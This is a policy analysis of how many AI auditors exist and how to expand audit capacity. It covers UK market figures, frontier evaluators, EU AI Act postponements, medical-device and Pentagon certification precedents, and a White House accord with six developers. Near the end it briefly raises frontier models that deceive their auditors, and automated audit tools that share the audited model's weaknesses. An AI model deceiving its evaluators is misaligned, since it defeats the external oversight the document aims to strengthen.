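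## How many AI auditors there are and how to get more

No one has a reliable worldwide count of AI auditors, partly because people disagree about what an audit is. Britain has the most detailed national figures, but they cover far more than third-party audits.

### What the British figures include

*Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, estimates that 524 firms supplied AI assurance in the UK, employing 12,572 people and adding £1.01 billion to the economy. These seem to be the newest figures available, since *One year on*, from the British technology trade association techUK, still used the 2024 market value in September 2026.

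| Type of firm | Number |
|---|---|
| AI developers | 225 |
| Diversified firms, which also sell other things | 182 |
| Specialised AI assurance companies | 84 |
| In-house adopters, which use AI and check it themselves | 33 |

A developer or adopter that checks its own systems is doing self-assessment. The 84 specialised companies are closer to third-party auditors, though many assurance suppliers sell advice, training or software instead of an independent opinion. But the count leaves out universities and non-profits, which do much of the auditing work on frontier models.

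The number of specialised companies has grown quickly, from 17 in a 2023 government study, although some of the rise may come from a different way of counting. Most of these companies are small. DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) acknowledges that third-party firms are a fairly small part of the market. It also forecasts that the economic value of the whole market will reach £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption fall, but much of that could come from software and consulting.

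### The evaluators of frontier models

Far fewer people examine the most advanced models. METR lists 25 technical and seven operations staff, plus leadership and policy staff. Foundations, individual donors and the UK AI Security Institute fund it, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the EU's AI Office. METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from frontier developers' employees, but it makes heavy use of free access to the companies' models. Apollo Research has 15 to 20 staff.

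Britain gave the forerunner of its AI Security Institute an initial £100 million in 2023, while the US Congress set aside up to $10 million for its American counterpart in 2024. Both institutes test models, but neither offers companies an audit opinion.

In October 2026, six METR employees began working in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Placing a team of that size at each of the six companies in the White House pledge would take 36 people, more than the technical staff METR lists. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, partly because METR has too few staff. That is a fair objection to relying on METR alone to oversee a whole company, but six people could still examine a few important questions well.

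### Large firms enter the market

The quickest way to add auditors is to bring in firms that already employ thousands of people. The Big Four accounting firms have the staff and know how to document evidence, but in the EU's platform audits they struggled to judge how algorithms behave. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that Booz Allen, a large US defence and technology contractor, also evaluates AI systems for clients.

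The largest announced investment is from Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture. Each expects to spend at least $1 billion over five years on building evaluation capacity, or about $400 million a year combined, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). If half of that paid for specialists who each cost $500,000 a year, it would support 400 people, which might double a field that Brundage and colleagues put at a few hundred. The companies haven't said how they will divide the money between people, tools and computing.

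Accenture's evaluators will test models and their safeguards from inside Anthropic. Anthropic pays for this work, though it says pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Accenture also makes money by helping businesses deploy AI, and in December 2025 it announced a joint business group with Anthropic to help companies use Claude. The AI Evaluator Forum's proposed conditions would rule out evaluators that have other significant business with the company they examine. The evaluation partnership could therefore add many skilled people but few who meet a strict test of independence.

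### A worked example of a backlog

Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000 systems need an audit and each audit takes 40 auditor-weeks, such as four people working for ten weeks. Suppose also that there are ten audit bodies, each with 25 assessors who spend 44 weeks a year on audits. The audits would take 40,000 auditor-weeks, and the audit bodies could supply 11,000 a year.

work needed = 1,000 × 40 = 40,000 auditor-weeks

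capacity = 10 × 25 × 44 = 11,000 auditor-weeks a year

audits completed = 11,000 ÷ 40 = 275 a year

time to finish = 1,000 ÷ 275 ≈ 3.6 years

The British total of 12,572 people is a poor guide to audit capacity. If all of them could do these audits, they would finish in a little over three weeks, which no one would expect.

| Change | Audits a year | Years to finish |
|---|---|---|
| None | 275 | 3.6 |
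| Assessors spend 48 weeks a year on audits | 300 | 3.3 |
| 50% more assessors | 412 | 2.4 |
| Only the 500 riskiest systems need an audit | 275 | 1.8 |
| Each audit takes 20 auditor-weeks | 550 | 1.8 |
| 50% more assessors and 20 auditor-weeks per audit | 825 | 1.2 |

Halving the work per audit or the number of systems shortens the wait more than the other single changes do. Cutting the work by 50% helps more than increasing staff by 50%, because it lets each assessor complete twice as many audits.

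The example also assumes that each system needs only one audit. If every system needed a new audit every three years, about 333 would fall due each year, and auditors completing 275 a year would never catch up. Yearly audits would take about 909 assessors instead of 250. How long an audit opinion stays valid can therefore matter more than any of the changes in the table.

Shorter audits may also miss more. Suppose one in ten systems has a serious fault, and halving the time per audit lowers the detection rate from 60% to 40%. The 275 longer audits would catch 16 or 17 faulty systems a year and miss 11. The 550 shorter ones would catch 22 and miss 33. Auditors would find more faults, but they would also give a clean opinion to three times as many faulty systems. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much people rely on the opinions. A regulator looking for the worst offenders might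 prefer many quick audits, while a hospital choosing a system would be better served by a thorough audit.

### Training new auditors

Training new assessors increases capacity, but slowly. Suppose the ten bodies hire 125 newcomers, who work at half speed for their first year and each take up a fifth of an experienced colleague's time. The newcomers do the work of 62.5 assessors, but supervising them takes the time of 25. Capacity rises by 15% in the first year, to about 316 audits, although staff numbers rise by 50%. The bodies could complete more audits by cutting back on supervision, but inexperienced people would be doing them.

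DSIT, working with the Alan Turing Institute, found that assurance firms train auditors themselves because relevant courses are expensive and few teach practical auditing. All auditors need to know about AI risks, regulation and the sector where the system is used. Technical auditors also need to understand complex models in depth, while governance auditors rely more on skills such as leadership and strategy. techUK's *DSIT's AI assurance roadmap takes its next step* describes people in the field as largely working out for themselves how to do the work.

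Training people who already have half the skills should be quicker. A financial auditor could learn to interpret a model evaluation, and a machine-learning engineer could learn to test a client's claim and document the evidence. Neither would be ready to lead an audit alone, but a team could include both. Trainees could also practise on models with planted faults.

### Competing with AI developers for staff

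The people best able to examine a frontier model can usually earn more by building one. Elizabeth Barnes, METR's founder, wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, a series of short forum posts, that METR has to compete directly with AI companies for staff. She said METR's main constraint is hiring excellent researchers and engineers, and that fundraising limits hiring because pay at the companies has risen so fast.

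With $10 million a year, an organisation could employ 25 people at a cost of $400,000 each, but only ten at $1 million. Raising pay therefore helps an auditor hire better people, but it can employ fewer of them unless its income also rises. A non-profit also can't offer shares that might make its staff rich. Training more evaluators doesn't fully solve the problem, because developers can hire them too.

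The White House pledge will probably make the competition for specialists worse. Stan reports that the six companies also promised to form internal teams to monitor model safety by 31 December, the same deadline as for hiring an external auditor. Both commitments require people from the same small group.

Strict independence rules would shrink that group further. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw from some of its work under the rules for financial auditors. Curi adds that a lead outside investigator of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR says he joined only after the investigation ended.

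AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and that people from frontier developers are well suited to evaluating models. Both points are true and help explain the conflicts of interest, but the conflicts remain. Until the field is larger, an auditor could hire people with ties to developers for their knowledge and have someone without those ties decide what the final opinion says.

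### Borrowing academics

Universities have people who can design experiments and question results, and tenured professors have less need to please a client. In Gujarat, staff from engineering colleges did the back-checks that exposed false pollution reports. Academics could similarly repeat part of a commercial AI auditor's tests, which would take less time than running a whole audit.

However, academics cannot easily drop their teaching when a developer is about to release a model, and their careers depend on publishing, which may conflict with the confidentiality an audit requires. Some also rely on AI companies for research money, computing or access to models. A university that wanted to supply auditors regularly would need full-time audit staff and the same conflict-of-interest rules as a private firm.

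### Specialists under a lead auditor

No small organisation has experts in all of biology, hacking, model internals, physical security and company governance. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors form consortia or subcontract some of the work. A lead auditor would plan the audit and write the overall opinion, while specialists examined the parts they understood best. Five firms could then share one biologist who would not have enough work at any one of them.

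Anthropic already uses several evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names METR, SecureBio and Accenture, and reports early talks with others, including Hugging Face. But using several evaluators doesn't by itself provide a lead auditor who is responsible for the whole audit and looks for dangers that no single specialist would see.

A consortium is also more likely than a single firm to have a conflict of interest. If each of five firms had an independent 10% chance of a disqualifying tie to the client, the chance that at least one did would be 41% (1 − 0.9⁵). The lead auditor would have to check every member and be free to replace any that had such a tie. It would also need to understand the specialists' work well enough to challenge it, since otherwise it would only be compiling their reports.

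### Britain's public fund

The British government's 2025 roadmap is one of the most concrete public attempts to expand the supply of third-party AI assurance. In it, the government promised a consortium of organisations that won't do audits itself but will develop a voluntary code of ethics and a framework of the skills auditors need, and work out what information clients should share. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology also announced an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund for new ways to identify and reduce the risks of highly capable AI.

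A year later the consortium existed, and BCS, the British professional body for computing, chaired it. But techUK described the code and the skills framework as in progress, and the field still had no professional body to set and uphold standards.

Most of the £11 million fund may go to better measurement instead of more auditors. In January 2026 the government announced a Centre for AI Measurement at the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's national measurement institute. NPL calls the centre a cornerstone of the fund, and ITPro's *What the UK's new Centre for AI Measurement means for the future* describes it as part of the £11 million. The contract is worth £10.5 million before tax over four years, according to DSIT's contract notice, *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026). If the fund covers all of that, about £500,000 would remain for anyone else.

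The government awarded the contract without competition, saying that technical reasons left no reasonable alternative to NPL. The notice sets targets of at least three research outputs a year and minimum numbers of projects, events and training or outreach sessions, but no targets for auditors trained or audits completed. The centre could still help a lot if it produced tests that every audit firm could use, because each firm would then spend less time inventing its own. But at about £2.6 million a year, the project is small compared with what Accenture and Anthropic plan to spend.

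Public money can pay for things no single firm would fund, such as shared test data or training places open to everyone. Governments can also use it to decide which risks receive attention. To protect auditors' independence, a government could give grants for methods and training without any say in the findings of particular audits.

### Insurers and government buyers

An audit firm is more likely to hire and train people if it expects work for several years. A voluntary pledge gives it little certainty, since a developer could lose interest after the first audit. Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK’s AI assurance market* lists uncertainty about the AI market among four barriers to growth. The others are customers' lack of information, benefits that go to people who don't pay for the audit, and poor coordination.

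Insurers could make demand for audits steadier by asking for one before each annual policy renewal, but they have a reason to do so only if the policy covers harm from AI. Brundage and colleagues therefore want governments to decide quickly on insurers' requests to exclude AI risks, and to require frontier developers that sell to the public sector to carry insurance that explicitly covers those risks. They also want governments to make frontier audits a condition of some purchases, especially in health and defence.

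techUK reports that investors, insurers and purchasing departments are already asking for more evidence of assurance, but it doesn't put a number on this demand. Its members include assurance firms, which would benefit from it. A buyer may also want only a certificate for the file. DSIT found that most customers currently seek assurance to protect their reputation, and a cheap audit with a familiar logo may do that as well as a rigorous one. Insurers and public buyers would get better value by specifying the access, staff time and level of assurance they expect, and by rejecting reports that fall short.

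### What automation could add

Automation increases capacity by reducing the human work in each audit. Suppose running tests and reading records takes 24 of the 40 auditor-weeks. If AI agents took over that work and people needed four weeks to check it, each audit would take 20 auditor-weeks and the ten bodies could complete 550 a year. Even if the agents needed no checking, the other 16 weeks of planning, interviews and judgement would limit the bodies to about 688 audits a year, however fast the agents were.

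Brundage and colleagues want auditors to automate their procedures wherever feasible, partly so that others can repeat them and software can keep monitoring a system after the audit. Automation works best for tests with clear answers. Automated auditors' success rates vary so widely between faults that a person still has to decide how much to trust an audit that finds none.

Automation can also weaken auditors' independence. An auditor may run its agents on a model made by the company it is examining, and METR uses free access from developers in its evaluations. A developer could withdraw that access, or its model could share a weakness with the model under audit. If every audit firm bought the same tool, they might all miss the same fault. Auditors would reduce these risks by using models from several developers and at least one that they run on their own computers.

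DSIT cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm. A popular tool could spread a bad measure across the market, whereas an auditor applying it by hand would affect only a few clients.

### How fast growth can produce weak audits

Customers can see the price of an audit more easily than its quality. Suppose a careful audit costs $500,000 and a superficial one $100,000, and both usually end in a clean opinion. A developer that only needs a certificate will choose the cheaper one. Careful firms then have to do less thorough work or lose business, and the number of audits can rise while their average quality falls. This had happened to pollution auditing in Gujarat before the reforms.

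DSIT says the quality of the assurance sold in Britain is unclear. Eric Syphard, head of AI at Booz Allen, told Curi that many evaluations don't measure how often models create software vulnerabilities or how much their answers vary. His firm sells evaluations, so he has a reason to criticise competitors, but customers can easily miss both gaps.

Quality controls also have drawbacks. DSIT points to the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of technology products, where approval took six months to a year on average and the cost put many firms off. A similar process for AI audit methods could keep small specialists out of the market and leave approved methods out of date.

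Repeating a sample of finished audits would be less of an obstacle to new firms. If the ten bodies in the example spent 10% of their time back-checking each other's work, they would complete about 248 new audits a year instead of 275, and auditing the 1,000 systems would take 4.0 years instead of 3.6. The delay is modest, and the back-checks would show which auditors do careless work and which firms should be allowed to grow.

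## Audit deadlines and the capacity to meet them

Back-checks add months to an audit programme, which matters most when the law sets a deadline for finishing it. The European Union set such deadlines before it had the standards, authorities and auditors to meet them, and had to postpone them in July 2026. In the United States, six companies will hire auditors by a set date, but the auditors have no deadline for reporting.

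### How the EU missed its own date

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. It gave providers of most high-risk systems two years to comply, and three years if the AI was part of a product such as a medical device. In the meantime, European standards bodies had to write the technical standards, and each member state had to name the authorities that approve and supervise assessors, but both tasks ran late.

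The Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed that deadline and then another in August 2025. The first harmonised standard, on quality management, came out only in October 2026, and the rest are still in development.

EU member states had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities under the AI Act. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that one week before the deadline, most were behind schedule and many had not announced their choices. Germany's law implementing the Act cleared the upper house of parliament almost a year after the deadline, according to *KI-MIG*, a statement from TÜV-Verband, the association of German technical inspection companies.

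The European Parliament and Council cited these delays as the reason for moving the dates when they adopted Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which the European Commission had proposed. The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have begun. The *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, shows the separate one-year delay for products.

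| High-risk AI system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring, education and biometrics | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Part of a product under EU safety law, such as a medical device | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

For some systems, the delay amounts to a lasting exemption. If a provider has lawfully sold even one unit of a model before the relevant date, it can keep selling identical units without a new certificate until it significantly changes the design. A vendor that launches a CV tool in November 2027 and redesigns it often would benefit only briefly, but a device maker could sell an unchanged model for years. Postponing the date by 16 months therefore exempts another 16 months' worth of new systems and gives companies a reason to release products just before the deadline.

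The EU did keep one deadline. On 2 August 2026 it gained the power to demand access to frontier models, with an evaluation unit of 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If the unit has to cover the 5 to 15 companies that the drafters of the Code of Practice had in mind, it has about two to seven people per company. The Commission has not requested harmonised standards for general-purpose models. The EU could keep this deadline partly because the Code lets developers proceed without an external evaluator if they cannot find a qualified one.

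### Who may assess high-risk AI

An organisation that wants to assess high-risk AI applies to a national notifying authority, which checks its competence and then notifies the Commission and the other member states. The German regulator Bundesnetzagentur explains in its guide *Notification* that only bodies that have gone through this procedure may do conformity assessments under the AI Act. The Commission has planned guidelines on the procedure and the skills it requires, according to a document on IPEX, a database shared by European parliaments.

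Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies for medical devices, expects designation under the AI Act to begin only in early 2027, because the EU and the member states must first adopt implementing rules. If so, no medical device body has been designated yet, and the same is probably true in other fields. An early 2027 start would leave less than two years for the authorities to designate the bodies and for the bodies to assess the devices. Team-NB thinks this is unlikely to succeed and expects bottlenecks towards the end. Its members would do the assessments, so they have an interest in easier rules but also know the work.

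Even a larger number of designated bodies could be a misleading measure of capacity, because under the amended Act each designation covers only particular categories of AI system. These are set by codes for the type of product, for biometrics and for the underlying technology. For example, a company that makes AI toys could not use a body approved only for medical devices.

The EU has tried to speed up designation. A body that already works under several product laws now need only apply once for designation under the AI Act, and where a product law has its own designation procedure, one application can cover both laws. The EU also lets existing notified bodies for products such as medical devices assess the AI in those products, under certain conditions, for 18 months from 27 July 2026. In October 2025, Team-NB had asked the Commission to build on existing designations, according to Taylor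 (2025) in *Euro Roundup*.

But this temporary power ends about six months before the product rules start. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's compliance calendar, lists 28 January 2028 for the bodies concerned, while the duties for AI in products begin on 2 August that year. A manufacturer could use its usual notified body if it is assessed early. But many manufacturers leave certification until late, and one that waits until spring 2028 would need a body with the new designation.

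Biometric systems must comply by December 2027, but existing bodies cannot assess them without a new designation, because the temporary power covers only AI in products.

Late standards make the shortage of assessors worse. Until standards or common specifications exist, biometric providers have to use a notified body, and some product manufacturers cannot choose self-assessment. Team-NB adds that assessments are more complex without standards. If missing standards raised the number of companies using a notified body from 100 to 150 and added 20% to the work of each assessment, the total work would rise by 80% (1.5 × 1.2 = 1.8).

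The amount of work could also shrink, because the EU is still changing what the AI Act covers. The July regulation removed machinery from the products to which the Act applies directly. The Commission will instead write AI requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028. The Act still applies directly to medical devices, but a separate reform of the device rules is under way. In September, TÜV-Verband's *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) warned that this reform could take devices out of the AI Act. TÜV-Verband again warned of exemptions and fewer independent tests on 3 December 2026, when the European Parliament's health committee voted on the reform. Its members sell such tests, but the uncertainty still gives notified bodies little reason to hire AI specialists for work that the next reform might abolish.

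### Medical devices

In 2017, partly in response to the PIP breast implant scandal, the EU adopted stricter rules for medical devices and required every notified body to apply for designation again. Bodies could apply from November 2017, but the first was not designated until January 2019, 14 months later. If the AI Act's procedure started in January 2027 and took as long, the first designation would come in March 2028, after the biometrics deadline and five months before the one for products.

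More than 50 bodies had worked under the old medical device rules. When the new rules took effect in May 2021, a year late because of the pandemic, only about 20 bodies had been designated to work under them. Devices with certificates under the old rules could stay on sale until the transition period ended in May 2024.

By October 2022 the notified bodies could see that they would not finish in time. There were 22,793 certificates under the old rules. Manufacturers had applied for 8,120 new ones, and the bodies had issued 1,990. The bodies expected to reach about 7,000 by May 2024, or 31% of the old total. That meant issuing about 264 certificates a month, a pace at which the other 15,800 would have taken another five years. Manufacturers did not need to replace every old certificate, since some products were leaving the market anyway, but these withdrawals were far too few to close the gap.

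In March 2023, the EU extended the transition to its new medical device rules because hospitals could have lost access to devices they relied on. The new deadlines were the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for most others. To qualify for the extension, a manufacturer had to apply to a notified body by May 2024 and sign an agreement with one by September 2024. Applications more than doubled between October 2022 and the end of 2024. Some of that growth would have come anyway, but the conditions gave manufacturers a reason to apply early.

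The problem was partly a shortage of assessors, but manufacturers also applied late and sent in incomplete files. Taylor reports that Team-NB is concerned that AI developers who are unsure of the rules will also submit incomplete applications, which need extra rounds of review and use up assessors' scarce time.

New EU rules would raise the share of diagnostic tests, such as blood tests for HIV, that need outside assessment by a notified body from about 8% to about 80%. A few months before the rules were due to start in May 2022, only six bodies had been designated under them. The EU responded by phasing in the requirement by risk, with deadlines running from May 2025 for the highest-risk tests to May 2027 for the lowest-risk. In 2024 it postponed these deadlines again, to between the end of 2027 and the end of 2029.

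By 2025, eight years after the EU passed the law, capacity had recovered to about 50 notified bodies with the new designation for medical devices. AI assessors start with less expertise than those bodies, which already knew how to examine medical devices, but the AI Act reduces their workload by leaving many high-risk systems, including hiring tools, to self-assessment.

### The Pentagon's cybersecurity certificates

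The US Defense Department has spent even longer moving its suppliers from self-assessment to outside audits. Since the end of 2017, contractors that hold sensitive military information have had to meet 110 security requirements, but they assessed their own compliance. In 2019 the department's inspector general found that contractors did not consistently meet the requirements.

The department's answer was the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). A rule from 2020 would have put certification by outside assessors into nearly all relevant contracts by October 2025. A year later the department redesigned the scheme and let companies with less sensitive information continue to assess themselves. The final contract rule, published in September 2025, brought the requirements in by stages:

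| Start date | What new contracts can require |
|---|---|
| 10 November 2025 | Mainly self-assessment |
| 10 November 2026 | Outside certification for much of the sensitive information |
| 10 November 2027 | Government assessment for the most sensitive work |
| 10 November 2028 | The full scheme, in all relevant contracts |

Under this timetable, full use comes three years later than the department first planned. The department estimated that 76,598 companies would eventually need an outside certificate every three years, or about 25,500 assessments a year. Around 80 firms were authorised to do assessments in late 2025, so each would have had to complete about 320 a year, or more than one every working day. Because the start is staged, the department does not need this capacity at once, but it will still need many more firms or much faster assessments.

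CMMC had advantages that AI auditing lacks. Its 110 requirements existed for years before the first certificate, so assessors could train on a stable text. The Defense Department is also the customer, and can refuse a contract to any supplier without a certificate. If the change to outside audits took this long even with these advantages, lawmakers should expect the same change in AI to take several years too, at least where thousands of companies must be audited.

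### The White House accord

The US plan for frontier developers involves only six companies, so the number of audits is not the main difficulty. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026, which set out four commitments without dates. The companies agreed on dates at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. Stan lists these dates from the White House statement.

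| Due by | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety monitoring team, engage an outside auditor, and say how and when it will introduce technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls, and try to have an independent committee of its board meet to check compliance |

The accord has no penalties for companies that miss these dates (Faisal 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). It also covers only its signatories, which do not include Microsoft or Amazon.

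A company could meet the deadline for hiring an auditor by signing a contract on 31 December, even if the auditor did not yet have the staff to do the audit. The commitment as listed doesn't specify what access the auditor will have, what level of assurance it will give or whether anyone outside the company will see the result. A review of a few documents and an examination lasting many months would both count.

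The short notice also favours auditors that the companies already know. Under the EU's Code of Practice, a developer looking for evaluators might hold a public call open for 20 business days, but the deadline was only 19 business days after the meeting. The companies could have started looking in September, but one that waited for a firm date would have little time to compare candidates or check them for conflicts of interest.

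The available specialists could probably manage six audits of some kind. If each audit needs ten people for six months, six at once would take 60 people, a fifth of a field of 300. But many of the 300 already have other work or ties to one of the six companies. If the companies asked only for limited assurance, the existing field and the large accounting firms could supply it in 2027. Audits that could detect deliberate deception are beyond current capacity whatever the deadline.

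### State laws

California and New York were the first two states to pass safety laws for frontier developers, and neither law requires an outside audit. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, that would have required developers of the largest models to hire a third-party auditor every year from January 2026, but the governor vetoed it. The law that followed, SB 53, has applied since January 2026 and requires large developers to publish a safety framework describing how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. They must also disclose how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model, but they can comply by disclosing that they used none.

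New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, follows the same approach and is due to take effect in January 2027. These laws may still increase demand for auditors, because a developer that has to disclose whether outsiders examined its model may want to be able to say they did. But they give audit firms much less certainty about demand than a legal requirement for audits would.

The clearest existing mandate is New York City's bias audit law for hiring tools, in force since 2023, although the city has enforced it weakly. California's privacy regulator requires yearly cybersecurity audits at companies whose handling of personal data poses a significant security risk. Companies with revenue above $100 million must certify their first audit by April 2028, those with $50 million to $100 million by April 2029, and smaller ones by April 2030. AI companies may fall under these rules, but the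 audits concern the security of their data, and a sufficiently independent internal auditor can do them.

California phases in its audit deadlines by revenue, which spreads the work over three years and gives the most time to the companies least able to pay. But a small company can hold very sensitive data. Similarly, an AI start-up with few customers could release a dangerous model, so risk would be a better basis for AI audit deadlines than size.

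### Postponing or keeping the date

The argument for keeping a deadline is that demand creates supply. An audit firm won't train people for work that may never come, and customers won't book an audit they can put off. Some evidence supports this. Within about 16 months after New York City began enforcing its bias audit law, 11 firms had produced audits that were published. The EU also kept the date for the first audits under the Digital Services Act, and 19 platforms and search engines published reports at the end of 2024.

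Auditors became available in both cases, although many of the bias audits were poor and the accounting firms struggled to judge algorithms. Both laws let companies hire any auditor that met certain conditions, without prior government approval. The AI Act instead requires authorities to designate auditors, and demand cannot speed that up before the authorities are ready. Some postponement was unavoidable for systems such as new biometric ones, because if the EU had kept the August 2026 date, a company might have needed a certificate that no organisation could lawfully issue.

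The delay was less clearly necessary for the CV tool. Its vendor is allowed to assess the tool itself, so a shortage of notified bodies doesn't justify giving it another 16 months. The better justification is that the standards were late. Vendors could have worked from the text of the Act instead, but at a higher cost and with more risk of misapplying it. The EU could reasonably have kept the original date for hiring tools and promised lenient penalties in the first year.

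Postponement also hurts assessors who prepared on time. If a testing firm had hired 20 specialists at €100,000 a year for the original date, a 16-month delay would cost it about €2.7 million in salaries before the work began, while competitors that had waited would lose nothing. After several postponements, the sensible choice for every firm is to wait, which will leave too few assessors at the next deadline too.

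An alternative is to start the countdown to the deadline only when the standards are ready. The Commission proposed a version of this in November 2025, with the later dates as a limit, but the final regulation has fixed dates. A conditional deadline would spare companies from complying before the standards exist. But it would also make planning harder, and companies that dislike the rules could benefit from slow progress on the standards, which their own experts help to write. Fixed dates seem better, provided that the EU does not move them again.

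The medical device extension required device makers to apply to a notified body by one date and sign an agreement by another. The AI Act's postponement sets no such deadlines for providers that need a notified body. With them, notified bodies would have known how many specialists to hire, and regulators would have seen a shortage coming. The EU could still add these deadlines for biometric systems and products once the first bodies are designated.

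Phasing in audit deadlines by risk makes the best use of scarce auditors, because they first examine the systems where a missed fault would do the most harm. The deadlines can still slip, as they did for diagnostic tests. Regulators also have to judge which systems are riskiest before anyone has audited them. Medical device regulators could rely on long experience of which devices injure patients, but an AI regulator would have to use rougher signs, such as how many people a system affects and whether they can appeal its decisions.

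Self-assessment can fill the gap in the meantime, but the chemical industry's experience suggests that it does little without penalties. The Pentagon's scheme is stronger because a senior official must confirm the company's compliance, and a false statement can lead to a lawsuit for defrauding the government. Regulators could add random outside checks. For a company that thinks only of money, obeying the rules is worthwhile if

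chance of a check × chance that the check finds the fault × fine > cost of complying

Suppose compliance costs €200,000, the regulator checks 5% of companies and its auditors find 60% of faults. For the expected fine to exceed the cost of complying, the fine would have to be more than about €6.7 million (200,000 ÷ (0.05 × 0.6)). For breaches of the high-risk duties, the AI Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so a large company could be fined that much. For small companies the limit is the lower of the two figures, which is €300,000 for a company with a turnover of €10 million. Even if the regulator checked every such company, the expected fine would be €180,000 (0.6 × 300,000), which is less than the cost of complying.

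None of these responses suits frontier developers well, because there are only a few of them and their systems are already among the riskiest. Postponing their audits would leave the most capable models unexamined as those models continue to improve. The White House could keep the 31 December date and add later deadlines for agreeing the scope and the auditor's access, issuing a first limited opinion, and publishing a summary of the findings. An auditor that could not finish part of the work on time would have to report what it had left out.
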